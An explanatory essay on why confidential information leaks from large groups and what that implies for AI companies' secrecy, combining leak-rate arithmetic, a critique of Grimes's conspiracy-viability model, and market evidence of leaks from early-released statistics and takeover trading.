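# Why large groups leak confidential information, and what this means for keeping AI development secret

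## What counts as a leak and what AI companies keep secret

Keeping information secret is hard when hundreds or thousands of people have legitimate access to it. Armies, intelligence services, drug makers and law firms have long faced this problem, and some of the information usually gets out. How much gets out, how soon and to whom varies greatly with the number of people who know, their reasons for talking and the way the organisation divides up its knowledge. The problem has become pressing for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which employ thousands of people and hold technology that rival firms and foreign governments want.

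In late February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a post for his staff about a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees three months earlier, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). The post reached the press on 4 March, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had put negotiations with the Pentagon in jeopardy. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the post's tone and wrote that the company had neither leaked it nor asked anyone else to. He did not say who had. Presumably someone on the staff passed it on while the rest kept quiet, though all of them owed the company the same discretion.

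### Leaks, thefts and insiders

A leak is any disclosure of confidential information, deliberate or careless, by someone trusted with it. An employee who forwards a memo to a reporter leaks, and so does an engineer who describes a training method too freely at a party. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, counts careless talk among the major risks to AI companies, because technical controls alone cannot stop people from saying too much in conversation or in a conference presentation.

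Theft occurs when an insider or an intruder takes confidential information for an outside party. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee in a case over thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. Prosecutors accused him of stealing the pages on behalf of China.

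An insider is anyone with authorised access to the secret, including employees, contractors, business partners and early customers. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the example of a company that licenses a secret manufacturing process to another firm. That firm's workers become insiders too, although the company that owns the secret did not hire them. If one of them discloses the process, by accident or on purpose, their employer could be liable.

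Organisations limit the number of insiders in two ways. Under a need-to-know rule, people see only the information their task requires. Compartmentalisation means dividing a project so that few people can see more than one part of it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes both in some detail. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, sometimes before their release, so its staff can know secrets from several competing developers at once. It sorts information into six levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved in a test know about an unreleased model, what it can do, when it is being tested and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even in conversations where both people know the company's name. METR also makes a separate copy of its software for each evaluation, which only the people working on it can open.

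OpenAI long kept most of its code in a single shared store, according to five people familiar with its practices who were cited in an investigation carried by NDTV. Anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate stores with strict access controls.

### What a non-disclosure agreement does

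A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises not to reveal specified information. It can't stop the person from revealing the information, but it lets the company take them to court if they do. A court can order someone who breaks an NDA to pay for the resulting losses. Mondaq's *What relief is available for breach of a nondisclosure or confidentiality agreement* lists these as the lost value of a trade secret, lost profits or added costs. Many NDAs also require the losing side in a lawsuit to pay the winner's legal fees. The company can also ask for an injunction, which is a court order forbidding further disclosure or use.

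Before any of these penalties can be imposed, the company must detect the disclosure, then gather evidence, go to court and demonstrate harm, according to *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper on how inventors can safely show ideas to investors. Any of these steps can fail. A company can easily notice a leak that appears in a newspaper, but it may not notice a private disclosure to a competitor. WIPO warns that the loss of a trade secret often leaves no sign.

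After a public leak, the company still has to find the person responsible. In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff were looking for the source of a news story about the design of its models and asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company then fired them for mishandling sensitive information. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A company that has evidence may still prefer not to sue. WIPO notes that legal proceedings cost money, attract publicity and in some countries risk exposing the secret further, so it can be sensible to send a warning letter or take no action.

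An NDA also cannot make leaked information secret again. An injunction can stop a named competitor from selling a product, but a newspaper's readers will still know what they read, and the newspaper is not bound by a contract it never signed. WIPO's *How to Protect Trade Secrets?* explains that a trade secret lasts only as long as the information stays confidential, so the leak may also destroy the company's legal claim to the information.

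NDAs are still worth having. They deter people who expect the company to identify them and who have a salary or savings to lose. They also help show a court that the company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, which trade-secret law generally requires. Gordon (2021), a lawyer at the American firm Holland & Knight, points out that an NDA can cover private information that would never qualify as a trade secret. A chief executive's angry post to his staff is probably an example. The law limits what NDAs can prohibit, notably when an employee reports wrongdoing to the authorities.

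State classification enforces the same promise much more strongly. A government vets people before it lets them see classified material, and it can imprison those who disclose it. In the United States, people with access also sign an NDA, but the Espionage Act backs it. AI companies can't classify information. If someone steals their trade secrets, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did in the Google case, but an employee who merely breaks an NDA by gossiping about a launch date faces dismissal or a civil suit. Classification still has two of the same weaknesses as a private contract, because prosecutors have to find the leaker and a conviction does not make the information secret again.

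Technical limits on access work before any disclosure and regardless of motive, because someone who cannot open a file cannot leak it. At METR, only the researchers on a given evaluation can see what the model under test writes, and the document system blocks staff from sharing a file outside the organisation unless they have explicitly marked it for that. Stephenson and colleagues would take the idea further. In their model, two AI programs, one for the inventor and one for the investor, run inside sealed hardware, where they examine the invention and negotiate a price. If they fail to agree, the hardware deletes everything. Stephenson and colleagues call this an "ironclad NDA", though by their own analysis it protects a secret only up to a certain value, above which breaking the hardware would be profitable. It also suits a sale better than a workplace, because a researcher who has to understand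 a method in order to improve it will remember it, and access controls cannot stop her from telling others.

### Secret from whom

AI companies keep secrets from at least four groups: the public, commercial rivals, foreign states and regulators. Information can reach one of these groups and remain secret from another.

Whether a company has kept a secret depends on which secret one means and whom it was kept from, as OpenAI's handling of a 2023 intrusion shows. A hacker got into an internal staff forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. Executives told the whole workforce and the board in April 2023, but not the public or law enforcement (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, citing The New York Times). Although an outsider had the design details and every employee had heard about the break-in, it stayed out of the press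 for more than a year.

When information leaks to the press, rivals, intelligence services and regulators all read it. A foreign intelligence service that obtains information may keep it to itself, because it has every reason to hide what it has learned. Quiet losses to a state or a competitor are therefore much harder to count than press leaks, so a long period without press leaks is weak evidence that nobody outside knows.

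Companies also have to decide what to show the outsiders they let in. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, but withheld model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. One proposed safeguard would bar an evaluator placed inside one company from working inside another at the same time.

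### Four kinds of AI secret

**Model weights** are the file of learned numbers that makes a trained AI model work. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without further research, given enough computing power. Almost nobody needs a copy to do their job. Engineers must be able to run and change the model, but the file can stay on a few secured servers through which thousands of employees use the model. The weights stay valuable as long as the model is better than anything a thief could build or get another way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continues, matching a given model two years later takes about an eighth of the original computing power. A stolen file therefore loses value over time and is probably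 worth most in its first months.

**Algorithmic insights** are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. One example, public for years now, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that anyone who had obtained this technique before its publication could have improved every language model they went on to train. They would still have needed the computers and engineers. Algorithmic insights also include knowledge of what doesn't work. WIPO counts unsuccessful experiments among valuable trade secrets, and a laboratory that knows which approaches failed at a rival can skip them.

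A small research team can keep some insights to itself. Many others are useful to the company only once they reach engineers and operations staff, and some can be explained aloud in a few sentences. Safety researchers need them too. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company's safety teams are privy to internal insights that require deep trust (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). An insight stays useful for weeks to years, until a better technique replaces it or others discover it themselves.

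**Plans, capabilities and release dates.** What the next model can do, when it will come out and how the company plans to sell it are matters for executives at first, but more people learn of them as the launch approaches, because sales staff, outside testers, cloud providers and early customers all have to prepare. Companies also routinely send some of this material to employees in writing. Mint's *OpenAI leaked memo slams Anthropic* reported on one example, a four-page memo on strategy and competitors by OpenAI's chief revenue officer that reached the press in 2026.

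Such secrets are small and easy to give away by accident. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on the display outside a meeting room, and about bets on public prediction markets. It also warns them against confirming that they do *not* have access to a model, since a listener can work out the rest by elimination. A release date only needs to stay secret until the release, which is often just weeks or months away. Candid remarks can do harm even after they are out of date. Amodei had to apologise for a post that he called out of date six days after writing it.

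**Safety incidents and test results.** These include break-ins, models that behave in unexpected ways and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The people who ran the test, the engineers who fix the problem, and the executives and lawyers who decide what to say about it all need to know, and an outside evaluator may know too. There is no launch date after which the secrecy ends. A company may publish an incident within weeks or keep it secret for years, and the incident can still matter to a regulator or a court long after the company has retired the model.

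Outsiders also have a stronger claim to this information than to a release date, since they may need it to judge whether a system is dangerous. Companies cannot always separate it from their commercial secrets. The news story that prompted OpenAI's search for a leaker claimed that a new technique made its latest model more powerful while revealing less of the model's reasoning. Such a technique would be commercially valuable, and a safety inspector would want to know about it. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and the companies told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to object publicly to a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

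## How the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know

A secret stays secret only if everyone who knows it stays quiet. A new training method may be known only to a small research team, while a release date may reach thousands of employees. In a large enough group, someone will probably leak even if each person is very discreet, and a short calculation shows how large that group must be.

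Let p be the leak rate, the chance that one insider discloses a given secret in one year. Suppose that p is the same for everyone and that one person's discretion has no bearing on another's. One insider then keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − p. Two insiders both keep it with probability (1 − p)², and N insiders with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them leaks is therefore

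1 − (1 − p)^N

Over t years the exponent grows from N to Nt, because every insider has to stay quiet for t years instead of one. When p is small, (1 − p)^(Nt) is very nearly e^(−pNt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of a leak within t years is then about

1 − e^(−pNt)

The product pNt is the number of leaks to expect on average. When it equals 1, the secret still has a 37% chance of surviving, since some groups will produce two or three leaks and others none. Setting the chance of a leak to one half gives the secret's half-life, the time by which it is as likely as not to have leaked:

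half-life = ln 2 / (pN), or about 0.69 / (pN)

If a company has 2,000 insiders and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret in a year, each insider has a 99.6% chance of getting through a forty-year career without leaking it. But the chance that at least one of them has leaked it reaches 50% after about 3.5 years. If each insider's yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, that time drops to about four months. Halving the number of people who know helps as much as halving each person's chance of leaking, and is probably easier. These yearly chances are only illustrations. Better values can be estimated from counts of real leaks from large groups, though the estimate for an AI company would still be rough.

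Conjecture, a small AI company, used the same arithmetic to justify a need-to-know rule for its staff. It wanted to stop the spread of ideas that could speed up the development of more powerful AI. If 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping all such secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% each it is 4%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would get out. At 99% the secrets would probably be kept, so the conclusion holds only if people are less reliable than that or the secrets have to last a long time.

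In a 2010 post on his blog, The Noisy Channel, Daniel Tunkelang calculated that a company of 20,000 people has a 99% chance of leaking a given piece of information if each person's chance of leaking it is slightly less than 1 in 4,000. At the same individual rate, a company of 900 has a little under a 20% chance of leaking it, and a company of 90 has a 2% chance. Growth alone can therefore turn a company that rarely leaks into one that nearly always does.

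### Grimes's attempt to measure p

Tunkelang and Conjecture both picked their reliability figures for illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the Oxford physicist Grimes (2016) tried to estimate one from history. He wanted to know whether the large plots alleged by conspiracy theorists, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He assumed that the plotters mostly try to keep quiet and that a single leak from any of them, deliberate or accidental, ends the plot. He left out discovery by outsiders.

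His formula has two parts. The first is a yearly failure rate, φ:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second gives L, the chance that the secret has come out after t years:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

For small groups φ is almost equal to pN, so his formula and the simpler one above give nearly the same answer.

To estimate p, Grimes used three American government secrets that whistleblowers had exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM programme for spying on internet users. Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. Frederic Whitehurst disclosed that the FBI's forensic laboratory was producing unsound evidence. Grimes assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. In effect, he treated the time to exposure as the half-life,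 then solved for p.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes deliberately used high counts. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and the 6,700 is the modern officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, although a much smaller division ran the study. Spreading one leak over more people gives a lower p, and Grimes wanted his assumptions to favor the plotters. For the same reason, he used the lowest of his three estimates of p, about four in a million, in all his later calculations.

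He then calculated how long some alleged plots would take to reach a 95% chance of exposure. A faked moon landing would take 3.68 years if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak knew about it. The suppression of a cancer cure by eight drug companies with 714,000 employees would take 3.17 years. A cover-up of vaccine dangers by the 22,000 staff of two public health bodies would take 34.78 years.

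### Are groups of 1,000 untenable?

Grimes estimated that each person who knows a secret has a 4.09 in a million chance of leaking it per year. At that rate, a group of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of a leak within ten years, and the chance takes about 170 years to reach 50%. These figures don't support his general conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable and prone to failure".

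The claim comes from a strict standard for success. Grimes asked how many people could share a secret while keeping the chance of exposure at or below 5%. The limit is 2,521 people for five years and 1,257 for ten years, though in the text he rounded the ten-year figure down to fewer than 1,000. A plotter might well want 95% safety, but exceeding the limit means only that a group's chance of exposure is above 1 in 20, not that it is bound to fail. Oxford University left out this distinction in its press release, *Too many minions spoil the plot*, which stated that fewer than 1,000 people can take part if a scheme is to go undetected for more than a decade.

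The choice of p matters far more than the choice of threshold. If Grimes had used his FBI estimate, a secret known to 1,000 people would have had about a 90% chance of being exposed within ten years, and his conclusion would have been right. The highest estimate from his three cases is 60 times the lowest, which is enough to make the difference between a secret that lasts about three years and one that is still kept when everyone who knows it has died.

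### Errors in the equations

Grimes also modelled secrets that need no upkeep, where the number of people who know shrinks as they die. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret and the number still alive halves every ten years. His curve for the chance of exposure rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell. But the curve is meant to show the chance that the secret has come out by a given date, which cannot fall over time.

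Grimes had put a changing failure rate into an equation that holds only for a constant one. Adam Jacobs spotted the mistake, and Jonathan Jones made it public three days after the paper appeared. Posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, Jones compared the falling curves to dead patients coming back to life. Robbins (2017) explained in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that, after ten years, the curve showed the result for a group that had always numbered 2,500, when the group had actually started at 5,000 and shrunk.

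Grimes replied the same morning and accepted the point. He said that his main results assumed a constant number of people, so they stood, and that for shrinking groups the error had made exposure look less likely than it was. About a month later Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation with one that adds up the changing rate over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The corrected curves never fall. In the example with 5,000 people, the chance of exposure rises to about 30% and levels off as the last of them die.

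Robbins, who had joined nmrqip's thread, was unconvinced by this defence. He argued that the conclusions survived only because Grimes had never tried the model on a period long enough for deaths to matter, and that what remained was a textbook formula with an unsupported number plugged in. The economist Richard Tol agreed that correct methods for changing rates had been in print since 1972. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, answered that nobody had applied the mathematics to conspiracies before and that three estimates of p were better than none. Bauch was right that the application matters more than the novelty of the mathematics, but the application is only as reliable as the estimates of p, which are the weakest part of the paper.

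The correction left a different error in place. Ross sets out the derivation step by step in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, showing that φ is the probability of at least one leak in a year, so it cannot exceed 1. Grimes uses φ as the average number of leaks per year, which can exceed 1. His formula therefore allows at most one leak a year on average, and even a group that included everyone on Earth would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. With pN in place of φ, the cancer-cure plot would reach 95% in about one year instead of 3.17.

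A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), kept essentially the same p but measured time in weeks, which raised this cap from one leak a year to one a week. With that change, a plot among some 887,000 drug-company employees takes 45 weeks to reach a 95% chance of a leak, while the yearly version of the formula gives about three years for the same people. The difference comes from the cap, since the unit of time has no effect on how fast a secret leaks.

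The cap makes almost no difference for a few thousand people with a leak rate (p) of four in a million, but it matters at higher rates. With 2,000 insiders and a p of 1 in 1,000, Grimes's yearly formula gives a half-life of nearly ten months, but the correct half-life is about four months.

### Learning only from secrets that came out

Robbins and other critics objected, more basically, that Grimes estimated p entirely from secrets that were exposed. Secrets that held are missing from the sample because nobody outside knows about them. Suppose 100 programmes of equal size each run for six years and one is exposed at the end. Someone who looks only at that one, and assumes as Grimes did that it had an even chance of being exposed by then, will overestimate p by a factor of about 70.

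Grimes conceded that using only exposed conspiracies might bias his estimate upwards. But he argued that the true p was probably higher than his figure, because he had made generous assumptions elsewhere, especially about how many people knew. He added that even small plots such as Watergate had come out quickly, but Watergate is also an exposed case, so it has the same bias. His generous counts do bias the estimate downwards, possibly by a lot. Robbins thought that hundreds or even tens of people might have known about PRISM. If the true number was 300, p would be about 100 times higher than Grimes estimated. We can't tell from three cases which error is larger, or whether they cancel.

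Ross points out that Grimes counted everyone on the payroll of the organisations involved as a plotter. Grimes's figure of four in a million is therefore closer to a leak rate per employee than to a rate per person who knows the secret. Multiplying it by the number of insiders at an AI company would probably make the company's secrets look much safer than they are.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) reviews the paper case by case and raises further objections. Grimes dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when penicillin was available and, in his view, the study became unethical. Hagen objected that the men had been deceived since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. He took this as proof that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades. The longer period only lowers the estimate of p from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. It is also consistent with the model, since at Grimes's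 own p, a secret shared by 6,700 people has about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years. However, it contradicts the claim that groups of more than 1,000 quickly fail.

Hagen also denied that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a telephone company technician, described the NSA's access to customers' data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm, but little came of it until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun tried several times before anyone took up the Tuskegee story. Grimes's p is therefore the rate of leaks that persuade the public, and the rate of all leaks must be higher. The higher rate is the relevant one for a company's technical secrets, because a rival who hears about a training method can test it and doesn't need proof that would satisfy a newspaper.

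In his 2021 paper, Grimes responded to the criticism that only a few people inside an organisation need to know about a plot. He said this argument fails for science because other researchers check published claims and would discover the fraud. His reply gives some support to his figures for scientific hoaxes, but it doesn't apply to a company's unpublished research, which outsiders can't check. For that research, it is right to count only the people who know. Grimes also varied p by a factor of 100 and the number of plotters from 25,000 to a million, and found that a secret lasts only if both are small. This result follows from the formula whatever the true value of p is.

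### When people leak for the same reasons

So far each person's chance of leaking has been treated as independent of everyone else's, but colleagues have the same managers and often the same grievances. Tunkelang suspected that p also rises as a company grows, because people in large organisations feel they have less at stake and because high hiring standards are hard to maintain. If p doubles while the number of insiders grows tenfold, leaks become twenty times as frequent.

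A shared culture also makes secrets safer than the average leak rate suggests. Suppose a company has 1,000 insiders who are equally likely to be all content, with p = 0, or all disaffected, with p = 0.002. The average p is 0.001. Content staff would certainly keep the secret for the year, and disaffected staff would keep it with probability 0.998^1000, about 13.5%, so the overall chance that the secret survives is 57%. If p were known to be exactly 0.001 for everyone, the chance would be 37%.

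Both versions of the company can expect one leak a year on average. When p is uncertain, though, all the leaks happen in the disaffected case, where later leaks do little further damage because the first has already given the secret away. The company is therefore more likely to keep its secret when p is uncertain than when the rate is fixed, and the gap widens with time. After three years, the chance is 50% with the uncertain rate and 5% with the fixed one.

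The effect doesn't require a leak rate of exactly zero, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that p can take any positive value, with low values more likely than high ones (an exponential distribution), and averages 0.001. The chance that the secret survives is then 1/(1 + mNt), where m is the average p. For 1,000 people, that is 50% after one year and 9% after ten. If p were fixed at 0.001, the chance of the secret lasting ten years would be less than 1 in 20,000.

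When p is uncertain, a year without a leak is also evidence that p is low. In the first example, a company that has gone a year without a leak has an 88% chance of being the content kind, so its risk of a leak in the following year falls to about 10%. If p were fixed at 0.001, the risk would be 63% every year, however long the secret had already lasted. But this reasoning applies only to leaks that the company would notice.

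Differences between individuals do not protect a secret the way uncertainty about the group as a whole does. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 insiders would never leak and that each of the other ten has a 10% chance of leaking in a year. The average chance is again 0.001, and the secret survives the year with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, slightly less than if everyone were alike. If the company knew who those ten people were, it could remove the entire risk by keeping the secret from them.

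Shared causes can also make a good record misleading. Suppose p is normally 1 in 10,000 but jumps to 1 in 500 in a year when management does something most of the staff find outrageous. That one year carries as much risk as twenty ordinary ones. An estimate of p from a calm period won't reflect this risk, and when a bad year comes, the company should expect several leaks close together.

Tunkelang's simple model poorly fits one case he mentioned, in which Google's staff kept its self-driving cars secret until the company announced them. If 20,000 people had known about the cars, each with the leak rate in his example, the odds against keeping them secret would have been 100 to 1. More likely, far fewer people knew, or those who did were more eager to protect the project than he assumed.

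### Former staff and multiple secrets

The N in the formula has to include people who have left, since they still know what they learned. When someone moves off a secret project at Conjecture, the company keeps that person's name on a separate list of people who know. A company with high turnover can seriously underestimate N if it counts only current staff.

Suppose a company always has 2,000 insiders, 300 of them leave each year, and their replacements also learn the secret. After five years, 3,500 people have known it. If each of them, including those who have left, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it each year, the secret has a 25% chance of lasting five years. Counting only the current 2,000 gives 37%. Including former insiders also shortens the secret's half-life from 3.5 years to about 2.9. People who have left may be more or less likely to leak than those who stay, because they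 forget details and lose access to files but no longer have a job to lose.

Companies also have many secrets, and a particular one is much less likely to leak than at least one of them. If a company has 100 secrets, each with an independent 5% chance of leaking in a year, it has a 99.4% chance of losing at least one and will lose five on average. It could make the news with a new leak every couple of months and still keep 95 of its secrets, perhaps including the one it cares about most. Conjecture's percentages for 30 people are for keeping *all* of its secrets, so the chance of keeping any single one is higher.

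The right calculation depends on what the company is protecting. For a single file of model weights, it is the chance that one secret leaks. A project whose existence is secret counts as many secrets, because any one of several facts might reveal it. Conjecture's policy, for example, treats even the company's interest in a published technique for faster training as something outsiders should not learn.

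In practice, secrets are not lost independently, since one person with wide access can take many at once, as Snowden did. Conjecture tries to keep the number of secrets manageable by treating each project as a secret rather than each insight, reasoning that people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. Tunkelang advised having fewer secrets, because employees who see everything labelled confidential stop taking the label seriously.

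## Measured leaks from large groups bound to confidentiality

Grimes could work only from secrets that had already come out. Financial markets can provide evidence of leaks even if nobody confesses, because people who trade on a secret move the price, and prices are recorded. Governments also count the spies and leaks they find among people with security clearances, but these counts leave out undetected cases.

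### Economic statistics shown early to officials

Until mid-2017, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) showed ministers, advisers and civil servants its most important figures 24 hours before publishing them. Forty-one people saw the monthly retail sales figures early, according to a Reuters analysis carried by Business Recorder. They worked at the Bank of England, the business ministry, the Cabinet Office, Downing Street and the Treasury, and each had to keep quiet for one day. A currency trader who learned the sales figures during that day could profit, since the pound usually rises on good news and falls on bad.

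Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, looked for signs of such trading in the price of pound-dollar futures from 2012 to 2019. Prices already reflect what forecasters expect, so only the surprise in a new figure should move them. The study defines it as

surprise = (published figure − median forecast) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the surprises for that statistic. If nobody knows the figure in advance, the pound should be as likely to fall as to rise shortly before a good surprise. If it regularly starts to move in the right direction, some traders probably know something. Economists call this early movement drift.

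Price drift before a release can be detected only over many releases. The Wall Street Journal analysed 207 British releases and found that government bond futures moved the right way beforehand 59.5% of the time. If either direction were equally likely, a share that high would occur less than 1% of the time, but the result doesn't show which figures leaked.

The table gives Kurov and colleagues' results for January 2012 to June 2017, the years of early access. It shows how far the pound moved, in hundredths of a percent, for a surprise of one standard deviation. The total covers the period from 90 minutes before publication to five minutes after.

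| Release | Officials saw it early? | Total move | Move before publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | Yes | 22.4 | 10.4 | 46% |
| Consumer prices | Yes | 14.6 | 7.2 | 50% |
| Industrial production | Yes | 11.5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | Yes | 6.2 | None detected | – |
| Manufacturing survey | No | 11.1 | None detected | – |
| Construction survey | No | 4.0 | None detected | – |

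A private firm publishes the two surveys, and no officials saw them early. The 46% for retail sales is an average, not the share of months in which the figure leaked. An exact figure leaked every other month and a vague hint leaked every month could produce similar averages.

The drift became statistically clear only about 30 minutes before publication, although officials had held the figures since the day before. Kurov and colleagues show that a trader with inside information does best to wait. Someone who buys pounds the previous afternoon might lose money on unrelated news overnight, and a large trade is easier to hide in the busy market just before 9:30, when the ONS publishes.

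### What happened when early access ended

The ONS stopped showing its figures to officials before publication on 1 July 2017, with rare exceptions. Over the next two and a half years, the drift before its market-moving releases was 94% smaller, and the pound's reaction at publication was 32% larger. The pound's reaction to the two private surveys at publication shrank by 47% over the same period, so markets had not simply become more sensitive to British news.

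The comparison is stronger than most evidence on leaks because it follows the same statistics before and after the change. The 94% figure is imprecise, however, because it rests on only 30 months of releases. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to the complete disappearance of the drift. Journalists were probably not the main source of the leaks, because after the change they still saw some figures early, in locked rooms without phones or internet access.

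Kurov and colleagues also checked whether the Brexit referendum of June 2016 had changed the drift, and found no significant effect. The effect of bad publicity is harder to rule out, because the ONS acted after months of it. The Wall Street Journal and Reuters had reported the suspicious price movements by March 2017, and the chairman of Parliament's Treasury Committee had then asked the financial regulator to look into them, according to Royal Holloway's *Changing statistical agencies' practices on early data release*. An official who had been tipping off a trader would have had good reason to stop even if the access list had stayed the same, so comparing the periods before and after July 2017 can't separate the effect of the shorter list from the effect of the fear of getting caught.

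There was also a suspicious move in sterling after the change. Business Recorder reported that in July 2017 the pound fell by just over half a cent a few minutes before the ONS published the June inflation figures, then fell almost as much again when they came out. One such fall could easily be chance, and the average drift in the following years was close to zero.

### Countries with looser and stricter rules

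In Sweden, nobody outside the statistics office sees the figures early, not even the prime minister. WVU Today's *Analysis by WVU finance professor for the Wall Street Journal prompts Germany* (2018) contrasts this with Germany, where the statistics agency emailed major figures to nine news agencies about half an hour before publication. At several of these agencies, more than one employee could open the email. Kurov, the finance professor, found that euro futures tended to move during that half hour in the direction the figures implied. Germany ended the practice in December 2017.

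Kurov's results for Britain and Sweden, which WVU Today also published, cover January 2011 to March 2017. Five minutes after an average release, the pound had moved by 0.139%, of which 0.065 percentage points came before publication. The Swedish krona had moved by 0.170%, of which only 0.003 points came before publication. This comparison agrees with the one between the periods before and after July 2017, but it is weaker because Britain and Sweden differ in other ways, including how heavily traders deal in their currencies.

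The American evidence is more mixed. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta et al., 2017) examines stock and bond futures from January 2008 to March 2014. Prices drifted before nine of the 20 releases that moved these markets, and this early drift made up about 40% of the total price movement on average. The paper estimates that traders made roughly $184 million from it over the six years.

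Drift was more common among releases with looser rules. Four of the 13 releases handled under strict federal procedures showed drift, compared with five of the seven from private organisations. Journalists received three releases electronically, with only a promise not to share them, and two of those showed drift. Reporters saw the monthly jobs report only in a locked room, and it showed no drift, even though it moves American markets more than any other release.

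The Institute for Supply Management's two business surveys don't fit this pattern. The institute didn't show them to journalists in advance, yet 62% of the stock market's reaction to its survey of service industries came before publication. Either someone inside the institute leaked the result, or traders had found another way to predict it.

### Could traders just be good at forecasting?

A trader who predicts a figure better than the published forecasts will produce drift without any leak. Some firms buy satellite images or credit-card data to make such predictions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes how traders moved the price of natural gas before the US government published its weekly figures for gas stocks. Later work attributed at least part of this movement to better use of public information.

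Kurov and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation for the American releases. Giving more weight to the forecasters with the best records improved predictions for five of the 20 releases, but only one of those five had shown drift. Prices scraped daily from online shops helped predict surprises in the inflation figures, which had shown no drift. Better forecasts were therefore possible, but mostly for releases without drift. The tests cannot rule out that trading firms used private data nobody else has seen, and the study leaves the source of the drift open.

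The British change is better evidence against forecasting as the explanation, since a trader's satellite images would have been just as useful in August 2017 as in June. Kurov and colleagues still call their results only suggestive of leaks. Royal Holloway, Sancetta's university, went further when it described the American research for a national assessment of universities, claiming that the price movements "could only be explained by information leakages". The research doesn't rule out other explanations. Leaks from people on the access list are the most likely explanation for the British drift, and a less certain one for the American drift.

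If the retail sales figures did leak, at least one person disclosed them. If exactly one of the 41 officials did so, and the list stayed about that long throughout the five and a half years studied, there was one leaker in roughly 225 person-years. That is about 4,400 leakers per million people per year, about a thousand times Grimes's estimate of p. This calculation excludes the ONS's own staff, who also knew the figures, and any additional leakers.

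### Trading before company takeovers

A company that wants to buy another usually offers well above the current share price, so the target's shares jump when the bid becomes public. Executives, bankers, lawyers and lenders know about the bid for weeks or months beforehand. Any of them could buy the shares, but a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date, offers a larger return for the same money. An option that expires soon and has a fixed price well above the current one costs little, because it will probably end up worthless. A sudden rush to buy such options suggests that someone expects the share price to jump soon.

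*Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2019) examined 1,859 American takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012 for unusual trading of this kind. Option volumes were abnormally high before about 25% of the announcements. The researchers judged that innocent causes, such as press rumours, ordinary speculation and deals that outsiders could have predicted, were unlikely to account for more than half of the abnormal activity. That leaves perhaps one takeover in eight with trading that is hard to explain without a leak.

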